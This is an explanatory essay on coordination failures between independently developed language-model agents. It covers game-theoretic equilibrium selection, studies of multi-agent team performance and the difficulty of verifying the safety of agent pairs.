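A language model learns about a game from a written description, whose wording can suggest a choice even when the payoffs don't. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, players had to match the signals A and C with cards 1 and 2. When the models wrote programs to play it, nearly all the programs paired A with 1 and C with 2, and they scored close to the maximum of 10. Agents trained with Other-Play would ignore alphabetical order and take the safe option, which was worth 8.

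Alphabetical order is less helpful in Cat & Dog. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so "light on" meant a cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which gave the opposite convention. In German, the order of the animals would change too, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

The way a game is described can stop players from coordinating even when one option is best. In a game that Hayler and colleagues tested, players choose a lever and score only if they all pick the same one. One lever was worth 1.01, more than any other, and a different lever had a big red arrow pointing at it. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro chose the most valuable lever, while programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would work well if every player followed it.

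As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose that all developers include the same short text in their agents' instructions. The text is an instruction to avoid any signal that could be replaced by an equivalent one, and any division of roles that could be reversed. With this text, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in every Cat & Dog game, whichever models played Alice and Bob. Without it, some pairings averaged below zero, although each pairing played only five games.

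In terms of selection functions, the text narrows each agent's rule until the rules together accept only one equilibrium, without any developer seeing another's agent. But the same text can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, players can use the early rounds to establish a convention and then profit from it. GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points in this version without the text but 50 with it, because it then took the safe 5 points in every round.

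In another game, two players must cross a fragile bridge that breaks if both stay on it for too long. The text raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate from 14% to 30%, as each player waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two Waymo cars similarly waiting for each other at a narrow passage. Yielding works well with human drivers, who usually take the opening, but it fails when both cars do it.

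### Teams of language models

Developers also join language models into teams on purpose, with the same goal for every member. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- *Independent*: the agents work alone, and a final step puts their answers together without checking them.
- *Centralised*: one agent hands out the work and reviews the results.
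- *Decentralised*: the agents debate with each other until they agree.
- *Hybrid*: a central agent directs the work, and the others can also talk among themselves.

They tried these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations (one model was no longer available for two of the sets). They gave all the arrangements the same tools and prompts, and matched their computing budgets. The table shows how two kinds of team changed the success rate compared with a single agent.

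| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

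Teams did well in financial analysis because the work splits easily. One agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft tasks don't split this way. For example, to make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. It used much of its budget on messages about these steps.

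Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread. Their main measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents wrote. By this measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, with the other two kinds in between. But independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, at 63% of tasks compared with 53%.

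A central agent helps because it can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer, but adding more communication channels can introduce new ones. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, misread messages and conflicting assignments made up 1.8% of errors in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. The hybrid teams also needed about six times as many turns as a single agent.

Most of these teams consisted of copies of one model, which gave them an advantage over agents from different companies. In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues mixed models in 13 web research teams. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member.

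### Do the results hold for newer models?

Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb from their data that a team helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and hurts when the agent succeeds more often. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 cases, each with 20 tasks. It is still a rough guide, because their full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores. The effect behind the 45% figure is also not statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same set of tasks.

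In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They ran about 7,950 conversations with a simulated customer, using six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5. The centralised team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. On average, it scored 28 percentage points lower. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as much text.

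Part of this loss may come from how Yang and Shi built the team. The planning agent never saw the exact specifications of the tools. When it ordered a change to the database, the agent that used the tools carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Their results also varied too much to show whether stronger models gain less from teamwork, as the rule implies.

Other work from 2026 mostly also finds that teams have little advantage over single agents when both have equal resources. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a tie between a team and a single agent even when the team had two to three times the computing power. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one model playing all the roles in turn matched a team of copies of itself for less money. Whether a team helps can also depend on the model. *WybeCoder*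 (2026) found that splitting up a programming task helped Gemini 3 but not GPT-5 or two versions of Claude 4.5.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a single agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read can't do worse than a team with the same reasoning budget. A message from one agent to another can't contain more information about the task than the sender had, and it usually contains less. The phone company is a similar case, since a single player who makes both decisions can't get stuck with the old connector the way two departments can.

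A team can help because real models don't make perfect use of what they read, especially when there is a lot of it. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a team in which no agent gives orders or sends messages to another. Each agent publishes its findings in a shared store and searches the store when it needs something. Searches favour findings that other agents have built on and return only a few results, so the amount each agent reads doesn't grow with the size of the team.

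With Claude-5-Sonnet, increasing the team from one agent to eight raised the share of planted contradictions it found in a collection of software manuals from 10.6% to 57.5%. The scoring did not penalise false alarms, which favours a large team. But the design also did well on web research, where answers are right or wrong. Eight agents with the shared store scored 79.8%, compared with 73.0% for eight agents that debated, at about the same cost. Adding agents to the debate barely helped and sometimes hurt.

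Results from newer models therefore support the 45% rule less well than they support Kim and colleagues' broader finding that how agents are connected matters more than how many there are.

### When goals conflict

Separately built agents will often work for people who want different things. Surprisingly, equilibrium selection is no problem when the conflict is total. Suppose that whatever one player gains, the other loses, and let u be the first player's payoff. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, then

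u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y).

The first and third steps hold because the second player, who wants u to be low, can't gain by switching. The second and fourth hold because the first player can't gain by switching either. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal, and (x, y′) is an equilibrium too. Two agents can therefore learn their strategies from different equilibria, and neither could gain by switching when they meet. This is why self-play can prepare an agent for unfamiliar players in a game like chess but not in a cooperative game like Hanabi.

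Most conflicts are only partial. In Chicken, for example, a driver gets 3 for going straight while the other swerves, 2 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 in a crash. Suppose one company's agents have learned that driver 1 goes straight and driver 2 swerves, while another company's agents have learned the reverse. In self-play, one agent gets 3 and the other gets 1, so an agent averages 2 over the two roles. In cross-play, the agents crash in one assignment of roles and both swerve in the other, so each averages 1.

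Developers would gladly adopt any common convention in Cat & Dog, but in Chicken each would prefer one in which its own agents go straight. They could still agree on a neutral rule, such as a coin toss that both agents can see, and no agent would gain by breaking it alone.

An agreement to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to keep, because each developer gains by quietly ignoring it. Cross-play tests would not reveal the problem. Two maximisers from different companies defect as reliably as two copies of the same one, so the gap between self-play and cross-play scores is zero even though both players do badly.

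Repeated play gives agents a reason to cooperate, but it brings back the problem of matching conventions. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the agents that settled on strategies like tit for tat were all copies of one model, and a different developer's agent might reciprocate slightly differently. Suppose one agent plays tit for tat and the other does the same but defects in the first round. Each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting indefinitely and average 1.5 points a round instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

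### No known selection function

The formal models explain many of these failures in general terms. They show why two conventions can both be sound, why agents do worse when they mix them, and why a stranger should prefer the safe option. They can't predict which option a given language model will choose, because nobody knows its selection function.

It isn't even clear that a language model has a selection function in the usual sense. A selection function depends only on what each option leads to. When Hayler and colleagues translated Cat & Dog into German, or replaced "on" and "off" with a red light and a blue light, the models' choices changed even though every option led to the same result as before. Qwen3-14B removed the wall less often, while the GPT models removed it more often when the lights were red and blue.

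A modeller could treat the wording as something the agent observes, as open games allow, but would then need to know the agent's choices for every possible wording. The agent's choices also vary when the wording stays the same, so the modeller would need the probability of each option, not just a set of acceptable options. The theory of approximate agents covers small departures from argmax, but an agent that turns on the light for either animal is not close to argmax in this game.

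The models of joined agents also assume that reading and thinking use no resources. An ideal agent can ignore a useless message, so receiving one never makes its decision worse. For a real language model, each message uses some of its limited capacity and may make important information harder to find. The losses in Minecraft and the gains from the shared store both depend on these effects, which the Nash product leaves out.

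### Safe agents, unsafe pairs

Safety is another property that each agent can have alone but the group can lack, according to Franco and Gershenson (2026) in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. Approving agents individually therefore does not establish which pairs are safe.

Testing the combinations instead requires a number of tests that grows quickly with the number of agents. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and testers must repeat every test that includes an agent when that agent gets a new version. Self-play scores can't replace these tests. In Cat & Dog, two agents that each score a perfect 10 in self-play can score −10 together.

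It may also be unclear who should do the testing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can test and change any of them. If several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, each controls only its own agents, and their interests may conflict. On the open internet, agents can meet others that their owners have never heard of, and no central authority governs them all. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures between organisations' agents cannot be prevented by any single organisation's controls. Preventing them depends on shared rules and public infrastructure.
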